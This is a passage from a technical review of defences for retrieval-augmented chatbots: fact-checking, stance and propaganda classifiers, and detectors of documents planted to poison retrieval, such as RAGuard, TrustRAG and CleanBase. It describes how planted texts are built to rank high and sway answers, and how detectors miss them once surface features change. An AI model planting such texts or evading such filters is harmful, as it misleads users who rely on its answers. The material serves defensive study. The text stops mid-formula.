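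Better retrieval won't prevent every error, because models can misjudge claims even when they have the right evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues gave small open models the annotators' evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with irrelevant passages. A model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, or 62%. A larger model from the same family was right on only 156, mainly because it declined to decide more often. Taking the majority verdict from five runs of the smaller model raised its total to 196, still leaving about a third wrong. Results would probably be better on a more typical mix of claims, because the sample deliberately included extra claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. A frontier model might also do better.

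In the 2025 contest, no system scored above 0.1 on either the "not enough evidence" or the "conflicting" claims. This weakness matters for a detector, which should leave a document alone when it can't tell whether a claim is false. Systems also struggled with claims about numbers, with an average score of 0.16, compared with 0.30 for claims about events or properties.

A correct verdict only helps if it changes what the generator writes. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked whether to include it in a summary for the user. GPT-4.1 included it in 90% of cases, and in 45% when the prompt also contained a sentence refuting it. For Claude Opus 4, the rate fell from 65% to 33%. Adding a warning about the source to the refutation brought both below 7%. Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations himself, so they were always right,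 and a real fact-checker would help less. The test also had no sound documents, so some of the improvement may come from models rejecting more documents of any kind. Still, if a model uses a document in nearly half of cases despite a correct refutation, a system that is confident in its verdict should remove the claim instead of just adding a note.

### The Evaluation Agent

Giri and colleagues published their Evaluation Agent in August 2026. It combines NLI with a search for signs of tampering. Before generation, it scores each passage on five signals:

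- suspicious phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions
- odd formatting, such as long runs of capitals
- contradictions between the two halves of the passage
- contradictions with the other retrieved passages
- a subject that doesn't fit with the rest of the batch

After generation, an NLI model tests whether the passages support the answer. The agent then calculates a Trust Index:

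T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F is how strongly the passages support the answer, C is how well they agree with one another, and P is the estimated probability that they contain planted text. The agent treats anything below 0.5 as untrustworthy.

With this formula alone, P could lower the score by at most 0.25, so even a nearly certain detection might not be enough. Giri and colleagues therefore also multiply T by a factor when P exceeds 0.7. The factor falls from 1 to 0.6 as P rises from 0.7 to 1. In their example, P is 0.9 and the factor reduces the score from 0.59 to 0.43. But if F and C were both 0.9, the same P would give a final score of 0.51, and the agent would trust the answer. F also doesn't measure truth, so a generator that faithfully repeats a false passage gets a high F.

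In the main test, the agent screened documents for 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, first with all the documents clean and then with 30% of them altered. This gave 85 clean cases and 15 poisoned ones. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, the agent was 91% accurate and raised no false alarms, while trusting every document would have been 85% accurate. The agent caught 6 of the 15 poisoned cases, but with so few cases its true recall could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%.

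The NLI part alone caught none. The five signals alone caught eight, with two false alarms, and were 91% accurate, the same as the full agent. Adding the other parts removed the two false alarms but also lost two correct detections, so overall accuracy didn't change.

When each kind of alteration was tested separately, the agent caught all 15 cases with an inserted instruction but none of the 15 with a swapped name or number, which explains the low recall. The misprinted dose in the clinic's leaflet would look just like those swaps. Giri and colleagues accept that catching them requires outside knowledge, but their agent compares passages only with one another and with the answer, not with a separate checking collection.

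The agent also transferred poorly to other settings. With Qwen 3.5 35B as the generator, accuracy fell to 71% because Qwen's cautious phrasing lowered the NLI scores of correct answers. Adjusting the threshold for each model helped. On FEVER, accuracy was 73%, again lower than trusting everything, which scored 85%. On a set of 40 rules for secure programming with mixed alterations, recall was 8.3%.

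Giri and colleagues didn't measure whether the generator would have repeated the false information, so nobody knows how many wrong answers the agent prevents. They used simple rules for all the alterations, and a determined attacker would try harder. Their benchmark documents were only 20 to 40 words long, and none was a naturally misleading page of the kind a web search returns. The check added nearly 15 seconds per question on an ordinary processor, though the researchers expect a graphics processor to cut this to under two.

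### When the collection is silent or wrong

The claim that nine in ten paediatricians recommend the MistAir 200 got no verdict because the checking collection contained nothing about it. This will happen often with small companies, local events and new products. Results on AVeriTeC understate the problem because the organisers ensured that the collection for each claim included the evidence the annotators had used. A manufacturer can invent a survey about its own product and be fairly confident that no guideline will contradict it.

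A collection can also contain bad evidence. For the 2025 contest, the organisers gathered about a thousand web addresses per claim, and Reddit was among the most common sites. The misleading documents in RAGUARD also came from Reddit. A post that one system flags as misleading could therefore serve as evidence in another system's fact-check. Schlichtkrull warns that attackers could plant false information in the sources that fact-checkers consult. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) points out that FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC all assume clean and complete evidence, so these standard tests can't measure how much damage such an attack would do.

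Checking a document against a collection of sources leads to a regress, because somebody must also check the collection, presumably against another collection that needs checking in turn. More fact-checking can't end the regress, so the operator has to stop at sources that deserve trust for some other reason, such as expert review or a record of correcting mistakes.

I don't think this makes the method damagingly circular, since people can vet a few thousand clinical guidelines much more thoroughly than the whole web. But a small, well-vetted collection, though reliable, leaves out most subjects, and expanding it to cover more claims lets in more bad evidence. An operator could reduce the risk by requiring two independent sources before treating a claim as refuted, as long as the software doesn't count two copies of one press release as independent.

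### Claims that are too new to check

False claims often spread before anyone has published evidence against them. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) argues that automated systems, as researchers had defined their task, couldn't refute most false claims the way professional fact-checkers do. It also found that models trained on a large fact-checking dataset relied on evidence leaked from existing fact-checks. Such a model may do well on old claims that journalists have already checked but fail on new ones.

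Donations after a disaster, for example, usually peak immediately, before there is much reliable information about who is collecting the money. In Schlichtkrull's experiment, fake charities were the most successful kind of attack, and models without any protection relayed 99.5% of them.

Even true news starts with little support, so a detector could mark a new claim as unverified rather than suspect, record the date and check again later. If little is at stake, the generator might use the claim and tell the reader it is unconfirmed. For a request to send money, waiting for confirmation would be safer.

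### Judging whether a text sounds true

Without outside evidence, a language model asked whether a document seems credible can judge only how plausible the text is, using what it remembers from training. It may therefore accept false claims that someone has carefully written to seem plausible.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested this with MISBELIEF, a set of 4,800 false claims based on real news articles from eight fields, including health and sport. Each claim comes with fabricated supporting evidence, which the researchers refined until a reviewing model accepted it. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible. Seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

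Without the evidence, the models were sceptical. GPT-5's average rating for the hardest claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91, close to "believe", when it was given the refined evidence. Across all the models, ratings rose by an average of 93%, though this percentage is harder to interpret than the ratings themselves because it depends on where the scale starts. Wan and colleagues also asked 800 questions such as whether to get vaccinated, and the fabricated evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions, often replacing cautious advice with something riskier.

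This response is partly reasonable, because a reader who knows nothing about an event should believe a claim about it more strongly after seeing what looks like good evidence. But the models could not check whether the evidence was real.

Wan and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that conventional fact-checking doesn't work against such evidence. The reviewers judged only whether the text was credible, and nobody searched an outside collection. In many cases the news article behind the false claim would have contradicted it. Outside evidence would probably help less with the hardest claims, some of which mislead by leaving out context.

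Their remedy, Deceptive Intent Shielding, has a second model describe the deceptive intent behind the evidence and places that description before the evidence as a warning. It lowered the ratings by an average of 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models. It worked best when GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, but GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, and a defender will rarely have the attacker's model. With warnings from GPT-5, GPT-5's average rating on the hardest claims fell from 3.91 to 3.37, so it still leaned towards believing them.

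A more serious problem is that the main results include no true evidence. To show that a model can recognise deceptive intent, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 classify each piece of evidence as directly supporting the claim, indirectly supporting it or opposing it. It put about 99% of the fabricated evidence in one of the two supporting categories. Honest evidence also supports its claim, so this result doesn't show that the model can recognise deception. If the second model attached similar warnings to accurate documents, the generator might become just as sceptical of them.

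## Detecting stance, framing and persuasion techniques

A passage can pass a fact-check and still be slanted. Researchers have built classifiers for five properties related to slant: stance, framing, subjectivity, propaganda techniques and media bias. People often confuse these properties, partly because one text can have several of them at once.

### One paragraph, five classifiers

Suppose a local newspaper prints this invented paragraph:

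"The council's reckless plan to charge drivers £5 a day will punish working families. Shopkeepers in nearby Norwell say their takings fell by 12% after a similar charge began. The council expects to raise £3 million a year."

| Property | Definition | What goes in and what comes out | Result for this paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | The position a text takes towards a claim | A text and a claim; for, against or neither | Against "The city should charge drivers" |
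| Framing | The selection and emphasis of some aspects of a matter so as to favour one reading of it | An article; one or more frames from a fixed list | Economic |
| Subjectivity | Whether a sentence expresses its author's own opinion or feelings | A sentence; subjective or objective | First sentence subjective, the others objective |
| Propaganda technique | A rhetorical or psychological device for influencing opinion | An article; marked spans of text, each with a technique | "reckless" and "punish" are loaded language |
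| Media bias | A persistent lean in what an outlet covers and how it presents it | An article or outlet; a label such as left, right or neutral | Unclear from one paragraph |

A stance label only makes sense in relation to a specific claim. A paragraph that opposes "The city should charge drivers" may support "The council should drop its plan." Stance also differs from sentiment, which is the positive or negative tone of a text. "The people blocking this charge are a disgrace" has a negative tone but supports the charge. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) labelled tweets for both and found that knowing the sentiment helps a classifier detect stance but isn't enough on its own.

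A frame doesn't show which side a writer is on either, because a supporter of the charge could also focus on the £3 million. The economic label only shows which aspects the paragraph covers, and this one doesn't cover air quality or road safety.

The subjectivity classifier labels one sentence at a time. The first sentence is subjective because "reckless" is the reporter's own judgement. The second is objective because it reports what shopkeepers said, although something other than the charge may have caused the fall in takings.

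Media bias is harder to label from a single text than stance, framing or persuasion techniques, because a one-sided article may be part of balanced coverage if the same newspaper publishes the opposing view the next day. Researchers often avoid the problem by giving every article the label of its outlet. But a classifier trained on such labels can do well by recognising an outlet's house style, and then fail on outlets that weren't in its training data.

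None of the five classifiers checks whether takings in Norwell fell by 12%.

### How people made the labels

Much of the labelled data comes from shared tasks, contests in which organisers publish training examples and then score every entrant on the same hidden test set. SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests, held one on stance in 2016. According to *Friends and Enemies of Clinton and Trump* (2017), the organisers searched Twitter for hashtags that each target's supporters and opponents used, along with some ambiguous ones. A tweet counted as "favour" if a reader could infer support for the target, even indirectly, such as from an attack on the target's opponents.

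*Stance Detection with Bidirectional Conditional Encoding* (2016) describes the contest's two parts. In the first, entrants had training tweets for all five targets, which included atheism, the legalisation of abortion and Hillary Clinton. In the second, they had to classify tweets about Donald Trump without any labelled tweets about him. The official score was

score = (F1 for "favour" + F1 for "against") / 2

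which leaves out "neither", often an easier category. A simple system by Mohammad and colleagues did better than all 19 teams in the contest. The two best entries on Trump generated rough training labels for him automatically, so he was no longer an unseen target. That was sensible, but it means their scores say little about a topic that nobody has prepared for.

*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) covered propaganda detection and used 536 articles from 49 outlets, 13 of which the website Media Bias/Fact Check classes as propaganda. Six professional annotators marked spans of text and labelled each with a technique, such as loaded language, appeal to fear or causal oversimplification (naming one cause when there were several). Two annotators read each article separately, then met a third person to settle their differences. The final dataset had 14 techniques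 and 8,981 marked spans.

The annotators' agreement with the final labels averaged 0.6 on gamma, which compares the positions and labels of the spans and equals 1 for a perfect match. The annotators had helped settle those final labels, so two people who hadn't conferred would probably agree less. In a pilot, one annotator often marked a span that the other didn't.

The contest again had two parts, finding the spans and naming the technique used in each. Finding the spans was harder, and the best entry had an F1 of 51.55 out of 100, with partial credit for overlaps. The organisers later found a bug in the scoring software but reported that fixing it did not significantly change the ranking. In the second part, systems were given the spans, and the best entry named the technique correctly 62% of the time. Its F1 was 77 for loaded language, 34 for exaggeration or minimisation, and 23 for causal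 oversimplification. The leading entries all used transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, though theirs were much smaller.

SemEval-2023 Task 3 gave entrants training articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian, and test articles in those languages plus Georgian, Greek and Spanish (*Hitachi at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, 2023). Entrants had to identify whether each article was opinion, reporting or satire, which of 14 frames it used, and which of 23 persuasion techniques appeared in each paragraph. The training and development data contained 26,663 paragraphs (*KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, 2023), but some techniques had no examples in some languages. Loaded language made up 22% of the labels (*Comparison between parameter-efficient techniques and full fine-tuning*, 2023). A system can therefore get a decent overall score while rarely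 recognising the uncommon techniques.

Separating subjective from objective sentences was a task at CheckThat!, a yearly fact-checking contest, from 2023 to 2025. According to *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), the distinction matters because a fact-checker can check an objective sentence directly but must first remove the opinion from a subjective one. One 2025 entry, *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), used both fine-tuned transformers and prompted language models. The 2026 contest dropped the subjectivity task. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) lists its three tasks as tracing the scientific study behind a post, checking claims about numbers and dates, and writing full fact-checking articles.

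### New languages, topics and outlets

A web search returns passages in many languages, on topics and from outlets that no training set covers. *Legend at ArAIEval Shared Task* (2023) reports that the leading system for detecting persuasion techniques from SemEval-2023 had F1 scores between 36% and 55% on languages it was trained on, and between 26% and 45% on Georgian, Greek and Spanish, which it was not trained on. Language may not explain the whole drop of about ten points, because the articles in those three languages also came from different outlets and covered different events.

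The 2020 contest drew its training and test articles from the same outlets, so it couldn't measure how well systems work on new ones. Even with the same outlets, the entries that ranked first and second on the development data, where teams could submit as often as they liked, finished 25th and 18th on the test data. This suggests that they had overfitted to quirks of particular articles instead of learning to recognize the persuasion techniques.

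Stance classifiers have become better at handling new topics. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter model already trained on NLI. They tested it only on topics absent from its training data, and its average F1 over "for", "against" and "neutral" was 0.889. The neutral documents, which were Wikipedia articles, raised that average with an F1 of 0.973. Excluding them, as the 2016 contest did with "neither", lowers the average to about 0.85. Most of the mistakes confused "for" with "against", which is the worst kind of mistake for anyone trying to balance the two. The test documents were also of the same type as the training documents, so the classifier might do worse on forum posts or press releases.

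Small classifiers are still used alongside large language models because they are fast. Labelling 20 documents took about 1.5% of the time needed to write an answer on a GPU, or 16% on a CPU. Yang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to label the stance of finished answers, when nobody was waiting for the result. Current language models are probably good at such labelling, since Yi found them good at describing what a reader would take from a message. But they did badly at recognising messages that were sound, so a model that can identify a text's slant can't necessarily judge whether the slant misleads.

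### Five fair passages, one unfair set

Card stacking, or presenting only the facts that favour one side, matters more for retrieval than any of the 14 techniques that Da San Martino and colleagues included. They left it out because a detector would have to compare several sources, but a retrieval system already has several sources to compare.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot "Should the city charge drivers?" and the retriever returns five passages:

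- a survey in which 62% of shops expect lower takings, with a note that only members of the chamber of commerce took part
- a report on night-shift nurses who would pay £100 a month
- a column by an economist who opposes the charge but accepts that it would reduce traffic
- a statement from taxi drivers, with their costs set out
- a council page with the hours and prices

Four of the five passages oppose the charge and one is neutral. But each is accurate and states its limits, so a fact-checker would pass all five and a propaganda detector would flag little.

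A detector can measure this by counting:

set score = (passages for − passages against) / all passages

The retrieved set scores (0 − 4)/5, or −0.8. Suppose the corpus contains 40 documents about the charge, of which 18 are for it, 16 against and 6 neutral. Those 40 documents score (18 − 16)/40, or +0.05, so the retrieved set is much more negative about the charge than the collection it came from.

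Five passages are a small sample, though. If the retriever picked five of the 40 documents at random, it would get at least four opponents about 7% of the time. A detector would do better to count stances among the top 20 or 50 results before the system narrows them down. The question also matters, because the same five passages would be a good selection if the user had asked "What do opponents say about the charge?"

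A simple average can also hide a difference. Five neutral passages average 0, and so does a corpus split evenly between supporters and opponents, even though the neutral passages contain neither side's arguments. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, therefore use the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. To match the corpus, half of the neutral set would have to move one step to "for" and half one step to "against", so the distance is 1, while the difference between the averages is 0. For the road charge, both methods give 0.85.

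Agrawal and colleagues label the opinions in each document before indexing it, so that the retriever can search by opinion as well as subject. This brought the retrieved opinions closer to those in the whole corpus, by 18% on a forum for online sellers and by 40% on reviews of one hotel. However, the retrieved forum posts came from a narrower range of business sizes than before. The researchers also measured closeness by comparing positive and negative sentiment, which works for hotel reviews but, as the tweets showed, can't replace stance in a political argument.

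Ordinary retrieval often returns a lopsided set of documents even when no one has tampered with it. According to Agrawal and colleagues, about 58.5% of results in one test, PIR, supported the position in the query. In another, BERDS, the results covered every perspective in only 40% of cases. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024), which introduced BERDS, used mostly two-sided questions, so more complicated disputes would presumably be harder to cover.

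Many systems try to avoid repetitive results with a rule called maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It chooses each new passage by its relevance to the question, minus a penalty for resembling the passages already chosen:

score(d) = λ · sim(d, question) − (1 − λ) · highest sim(d, any chosen passage)

MMR doesn't balance stances, and it can make the imbalance worse. "The charge will help shops" and "The charge will not help shops" have similar vectors, so MMR tends to keep one and drop the other. The nurses, the taxi drivers and the economist all oppose the charge, but they use different words, so MMR could keep all three.

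### Does a one-sided set produce a one-sided answer?

In a test with 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, Yang and colleagues added documents that all supported one side, then had Claude Opus 4.8 answer from the top five results. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and, after a review of doubtful cases, accepted that all 252 made verifiable claims backed by their sources. An answer in favour counted as +1, a neutral one as 0 and one against as −1.

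When the added documents made up on average 18.9% of the argumentative documents on a topic, answers averaged +0.37 if the added documents were in favour and −0.33 if they were against. The questions and the rest of the corpus stayed the same, so the added documents caused the 0.70 gap. At a share of 6.4%, the averages were +0.12 and −0.13. Answers from four other generators, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, also shifted towards the documents' stance, though those from Gemma 4 31B moved only to −0.10 when the documents were against.

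An earlier test, *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), suggests that the effect depends on the issue. It gave nine models human-written arguments on 107 disputed questions, with the arguments all on one side, split three to one, or balanced. Most models changed their answers on many issues. But in 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model already chose the same side at least 95% of the time without any arguments, and on some issues even one-sided arguments failed to move it. In one case, one-sided arguments against a TikTok ban increased Llama 3.1 8B's support for the ban by 12 points. The prompts forced a choice between two sides, so the results probably exaggerate how firmly models take sides in ordinary use.

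Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83% of runs when it was given no arguments. Giving it any arguments, even balanced ones, made refusals on such issues much rarer. Retrieving documents may therefore lead an otherwise cautious model to take sides.

To correct this, Yang and colleagues reserve places in the prompt by stance. Their software labels the stance of the top 20 results and takes the two highest-ranking passages for, the two highest-ranking against and one neutral, searching down to rank 50 if a group is short. It also tells the generator that the documents may be unbalanced. With the largest number of supportive documents, the average stance of the answers fell from +0.37 to +0.26 with the instruction alone, +0.15 with the reserved places alone and +0.02 with both. The instruction alone had less effect because it can't add arguments that aren't in the prompt.

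The result is encouraging, but it depends on errors cancelling out. The classifier labelled 90.5% of the added documents correctly. If that accuracy held for every passage and the errors were independent, all four passages with reserved places would be labelled correctly only about 67% of the time. Errors in both directions keep the average near zero over 210 questions, but a particular user may still get three passages against and one for.

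A more basic problem is that two-against-two is the wrong target for questions that have an answer. For "Does moist air cure croup within an hour?", a system following the rule would search as far as rank 50 for two passages supporting "yes", and give them as much space as two clinical reviews. Yang and colleagues restrict their method to questions without a widely accepted answer, so a real system would first have to recognise those questions. Agrawal and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of uncertainty, arguing that more evidence should narrow the answer to a factual question, but a survey of opinions should preserve the range people hold. They criticise RAGUARD, the test set of Reddit posts, for treating discussion as misinformation to filter out. This criticism seems too strong for claims that PolitiFact could settle, though it fits the opinion posts in the set better.

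Comparing a set of retrieved documents with its corpus doesn't avoid the problem, because the corpus isn't a neutral standard. If one side has published far more, or someone has flooded the corpus with documents, a representative sample will be just as lopsided. An operator can at least compare the set with a collection it trusts, or tell the user that the search found documents from only one side.

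### Which passage wins

Even when a set contains both sides, the generator may find one passage more convincing than another. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied why. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and collected real web pages that answered yes and no. Then they showed a model one paragraph from each side and recorded which answer it gave:

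win rate of a paragraph = share of its pairings in which the model gave its answer

Each paragraph was paired with at least five opposing paragraphs, and each pair appeared in both orders because models can favour whichever text comes first or last. The version for Llama 2 had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

Relevance to the question predicted the win rate much better than style did. For every model except GPT-4, paragraphs whose vectors were closer to the question's won more often. Readability made no difference. Wan, Wallace and Klein then edited the paragraphs and found that adding a single opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate considerably. Scientific references, extra information and a more objective tone, which tend to make people trust a text, either didn't improve the win rate or slightly lowered it.

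Some of this preference is reasonable. The prompt told the models to use only the text they were given, and a paragraph that addresses the question directly is more useful for that than one that mentions it in passing. But the opening line still helped even though it added no evidence. Because the retriever has already favoured passages that resemble the question, a page written around the user's exact words has an advantage in both the ranking and the answer.

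Triedman and Shmatikov object that the questions weren't neutrally worded, and models tend to agree with whatever a prompt seems to assume. This is a good reason not to treat the win rates as a measure of a model's openness to each side. The wording matters less for the effects of the edits, because the question was the same before and after each one.

The models in that study are now old, and later experiments have changed the set-up too much to count as replications. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on invented disputes between two sources whose past accuracy the model could see. They then swapped the two track records and measured the change in the model's choices:

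effect = P(model chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B | A's source has the better record)

In the main set of scenarios, Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified which source had the better record 99.5% of the time, yet the swap had no effect on its choices. The swap shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, the maximum, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 33. Changing the order of the text shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 14 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 44, so text order can unintentionally favour one side even in a balanced set.

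Some current models respond to more than relevance, at least when the prompt plainly states a source's record, which web pages seldom do. *AuthorityBench* (2026) found that models generally became worse at judging a site's authority when they also saw the text of its page. An operator who wants the generator to consider a source's record should probably write it into the prompt, then test whether that model uses it.

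Wan, Wallace and Klein also asked the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, from 1 to 5. The ratings had little correlation with the win rates, so a detector may get the wrong answer if it asks a model which passages are likely to sway it. Swapping passages in and out is a more reliable test.

### From persuasion techniques to misleading

Detecting propaganda is not the same as detecting misleading documents, although the two are related. *Team DoNotDistribute at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) describes propagandist articles as "misleading in nature", and many of the articles in that contest came from outlets with a poor reputation. Two invented passages about the road charge illustrate the difference.

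Suppose a campaign leaflet reads, "Our children are choking! Traffic fumes kill 40 people in this city every year. Back the charge, or live with the shame," and the figure of 40 is the health agency's estimate. A persuasion-technique classifier could flag loaded language, an appeal to fear and a black-and-white choice, even though the factual claim is sound.

A news report reads: "A transport department review found that the charge in Norwell had no measurable effect on traffic. Vehicle counts stayed within 1% of the previous year's." Suppose the review found that traffic fell by 18%. Both sentences are calm and objective in form, so the classifier finds no persuasion techniques in them. A system that removed whichever passage used more techniques would keep this false report and delete an accurate leaflet written to persuade.

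The contest's own examples show the same gap between using a persuasion technique and misleading readers. Da San Martino and colleagues illustrate repetition with a line from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, and name-calling with a headline in which the World Health Organization calls the coronavirus "Public Enemy Number 1". Both are fair examples of the techniques, but neither is likely to leave anyone with a false belief.

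Some techniques are more closely associated with misleading text than others. Exaggeration was common among Yi's misleading messages, and causal oversimplification can give a reader the wrong idea of why something happened. The classifiers are best at detecting loaded language, which is the least useful of the techniques for judging whether a passage is misleading. The best entry in 2020 was much worse at recognising exaggeration and causal oversimplification.

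More training data might not fix this, because the annotators had to judge each technique from the article alone. That works for a word like "reckless". But one example of minimisation is Donald Trump's statement that the coronavirus risk to Americans "remains very low", and nobody can tell whether that plays down the risk without knowing how high it was.

Technique labels are more useful for deciding what to check first than for deciding what to delete. If a passage blames a single cause for a city's empty shops, the system can send that sentence to a fact-checker and leave the rest alone. Deleting passages because of their tone would remove the work of honest campaigners along with that of dishonest ones, and might remove more from one political side than the other.

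## Detecting documents planted to be retrieved

Someone who wants a chatbot to give a particular answer can add text to its corpus and hope that the retriever picks it. Planting text this way can leave traces in it, which a detector can look for without checking whether the text is true. Such a detector needs no trusted collection of evidence, so it could in principle flag the manufacturer's invented survey of paediatricians, even though a fact-checker would find nothing about it.

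A few planted documents can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), adding one planted document per question to a corpus cut a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy from 78% to 28%. In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 answered none of 100 questions correctly with five planted texts per question. Both papers used texts from PoisonedRAG, a research attack that has become the usual test for these detectors.

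A planted text has to rank high for the question and push the generator towards one answer. Most of the signals below come from one of those requirements.

### Improbable words

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text word by word and gives each word a probability based on the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p(word i | earlier words))

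Suppose a model gives the words of "the child kept coughing" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is 0.01 to the power of −1/4, or about 3.2. The perplexity would be about the same if each word were one of three equally likely options. If the last word were "trumpet", with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would be about 22.

Perplexity should flag text that a program has assembled to influence the retriever, because such text often makes little sense. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) found that perplexity catches this text but can't separate fluent planted text from ordinary text. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) set a perplexity threshold that wrongly flagged under 1% of sound passages, but it missed all of PoisonedRAG's own passages on one set of questions. Honest text, such as a list of drug names or a clumsy translation,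 may also have higher perplexity than a well-written lie.

### The RAGuard filter

Cheng and colleagues' filter, RAGuard (not the RAGUARD test set), combines perplexity with two other ideas. It first retrieves 15 passages instead of the usual 5, so even if five planted texts take the top places, the list still includes ten other passages.

RAGuard then splits each passage in two and scores each half by the logarithm of its perplexity. If the first half scores 5.6 and the second 3.0, the average of 4.3 might be normal, but the gap of 2.6 would be unusual, since honest writing tends to be about equally predictable throughout. To decide what counts as unusual, the filter scores 1,000 random texts from the corpus. It flags a passage if the gap falls in the lowest or highest 2.5% of that sample, or if the higher of the two scores falls in the highest 2.5%.

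The last test flags passages whose vectors are unusually close to the question's. Cheng and colleagues say the threshold for this test also came from the random sample. But a retriever picks the few closest passages out of millions, so nearly all of them should be closer to the question than 97.5% of random texts, and the filter would flag almost everything. It evidently didn't, so the threshold must have come from somewhere else. Kumar and Sahaym, who rebuilt the filter, set its thresholds from sound passages that the retriever had picked.

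On three standard question sets, RAGuard caught between 92% and 96% of the PoisonedRAG texts and wrongly flagged between 3% and 10% of the sound ones. The "detection accuracy" that Cheng and colleagues report is nearly always just recall. GPT-3.5 then answered at least 97% of the questions correctly. But retrieving more passages helps only if sound ones exist. Most questions had at most five relevant sound texts, and accuracy began to fall when more than seven texts were planted.

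The tests of RAGuard's separate parts don't fit these results. RAGuard removes a passage if any of its conditions holds, so dropping a condition cannot increase the number of flags. Yet on one set of questions, a version without the worse-half test wrongly flagged 40% of sound passages, while the full filter flagged 2.8%. On another set, the perplexity tests alone caught 65% of planted texts and the similarity test alone caught 20%. Together they could catch at most 85%, but the reported figure is 92%. The versions may have used different thresholds, but until someone explains the discrepancies, the headline figures deserve some caution.

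Kumar and Sahaym retested RAGuard with their own version, which missed 19% of PoisonedRAG's passages, compared with about 4% in the original test on the same questions. When they removed one surface feature that the test passages shared, and changed nothing else, it missed 76%. The original code isn't public, so their version may differ from it in important ways. But an increase that large suggests that the filter had mostly learned to recognise a feature of one research attack. They also found that 12 of 21 published evaluations of such defences don't report a false positive rate at the threshold the defence would use.

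### Copies and clusters

If one person or program writes several passages to support the same false answer, the passages will probably resemble one another. The simplest check removes exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each text. Changing a single letter changes the hash, so this check catches little. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy under attack from zero to between 13% and 21%.

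The ROUGE-L measure can identify near-copies using the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. "Moist air cures croup within an hour" has seven words and "Moist air cures croup in under an hour" has eight. They share six in order, which gives a score of 2 × 6 / (7 + 8), or 0.8.

Passages can also share a meaning without sharing many words, and then their vectors will be close together. *BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains why planted texts cluster like this. Each text's vector has to be close to the question's vector, and attackers make similar changes to the texts to achieve this. Honest passages come from different authors with different purposes, so their vectors are more scattered.

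TrustRAG looks for groups of planted passages with K-means, which sorts points into a fixed number of groups, here two. K-means picks two centres, assigns each passage to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It always produces two groups, even if no passage is planted, so TrustRAG also uses ROUGE-L to avoid deleting a group that merely pairs a planted text with a sound one.

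The method still removes a lot of sound text. Cheng and colleagues found that TrustRAG wrongly flagged between 20% and 47% of sound passages when there was no attack. They were promoting a rival filter, but Kumar and Sahaym got a similar figure, 24%, for TrustRAG's clustering stage. Answers can remain nearly as accurate despite this loss. In Zhou and colleagues' own test without planted text, clustering lowered the Mistral model's accuracy from 78% to 74%.

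A lone planted document has no similar planted documents to cluster with. In the test with one such document per question, clustering alone raised the Mistral model's accuracy only from 28% to 38%. Adding TrustRAG's next stage, in which the generator checks the passages for contradictions and compares them with information it learned in training, raised accuracy to 74%.

Clustering can also run before anybody asks a question. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, link each document in a corpus to its most similar neighbours, then keep only the unusually strong links:

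threshold = average similarity + z × standard deviation

If the similarities between linked documents averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08, setting z to 3 would keep only links above 0.84. CleanBase flags any group of three or more documents that all remain linked to one another. On one set of questions, removing the flagged documents cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97% to 6%.

Jin and colleagues found that their false positives did little harm, because other sound documents contained the same information. This may not hold in every corpus. CleanBase removes the whole group, so if the only documents on a subject are five copies of the same notice, removing them leaves the corpus with nothing on that subject.

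Gao and colleagues' own detector uses rankings instead of groups. It takes each retrieved passage, searches with that passage as if it were the question, and compares the new order of results with the original one:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

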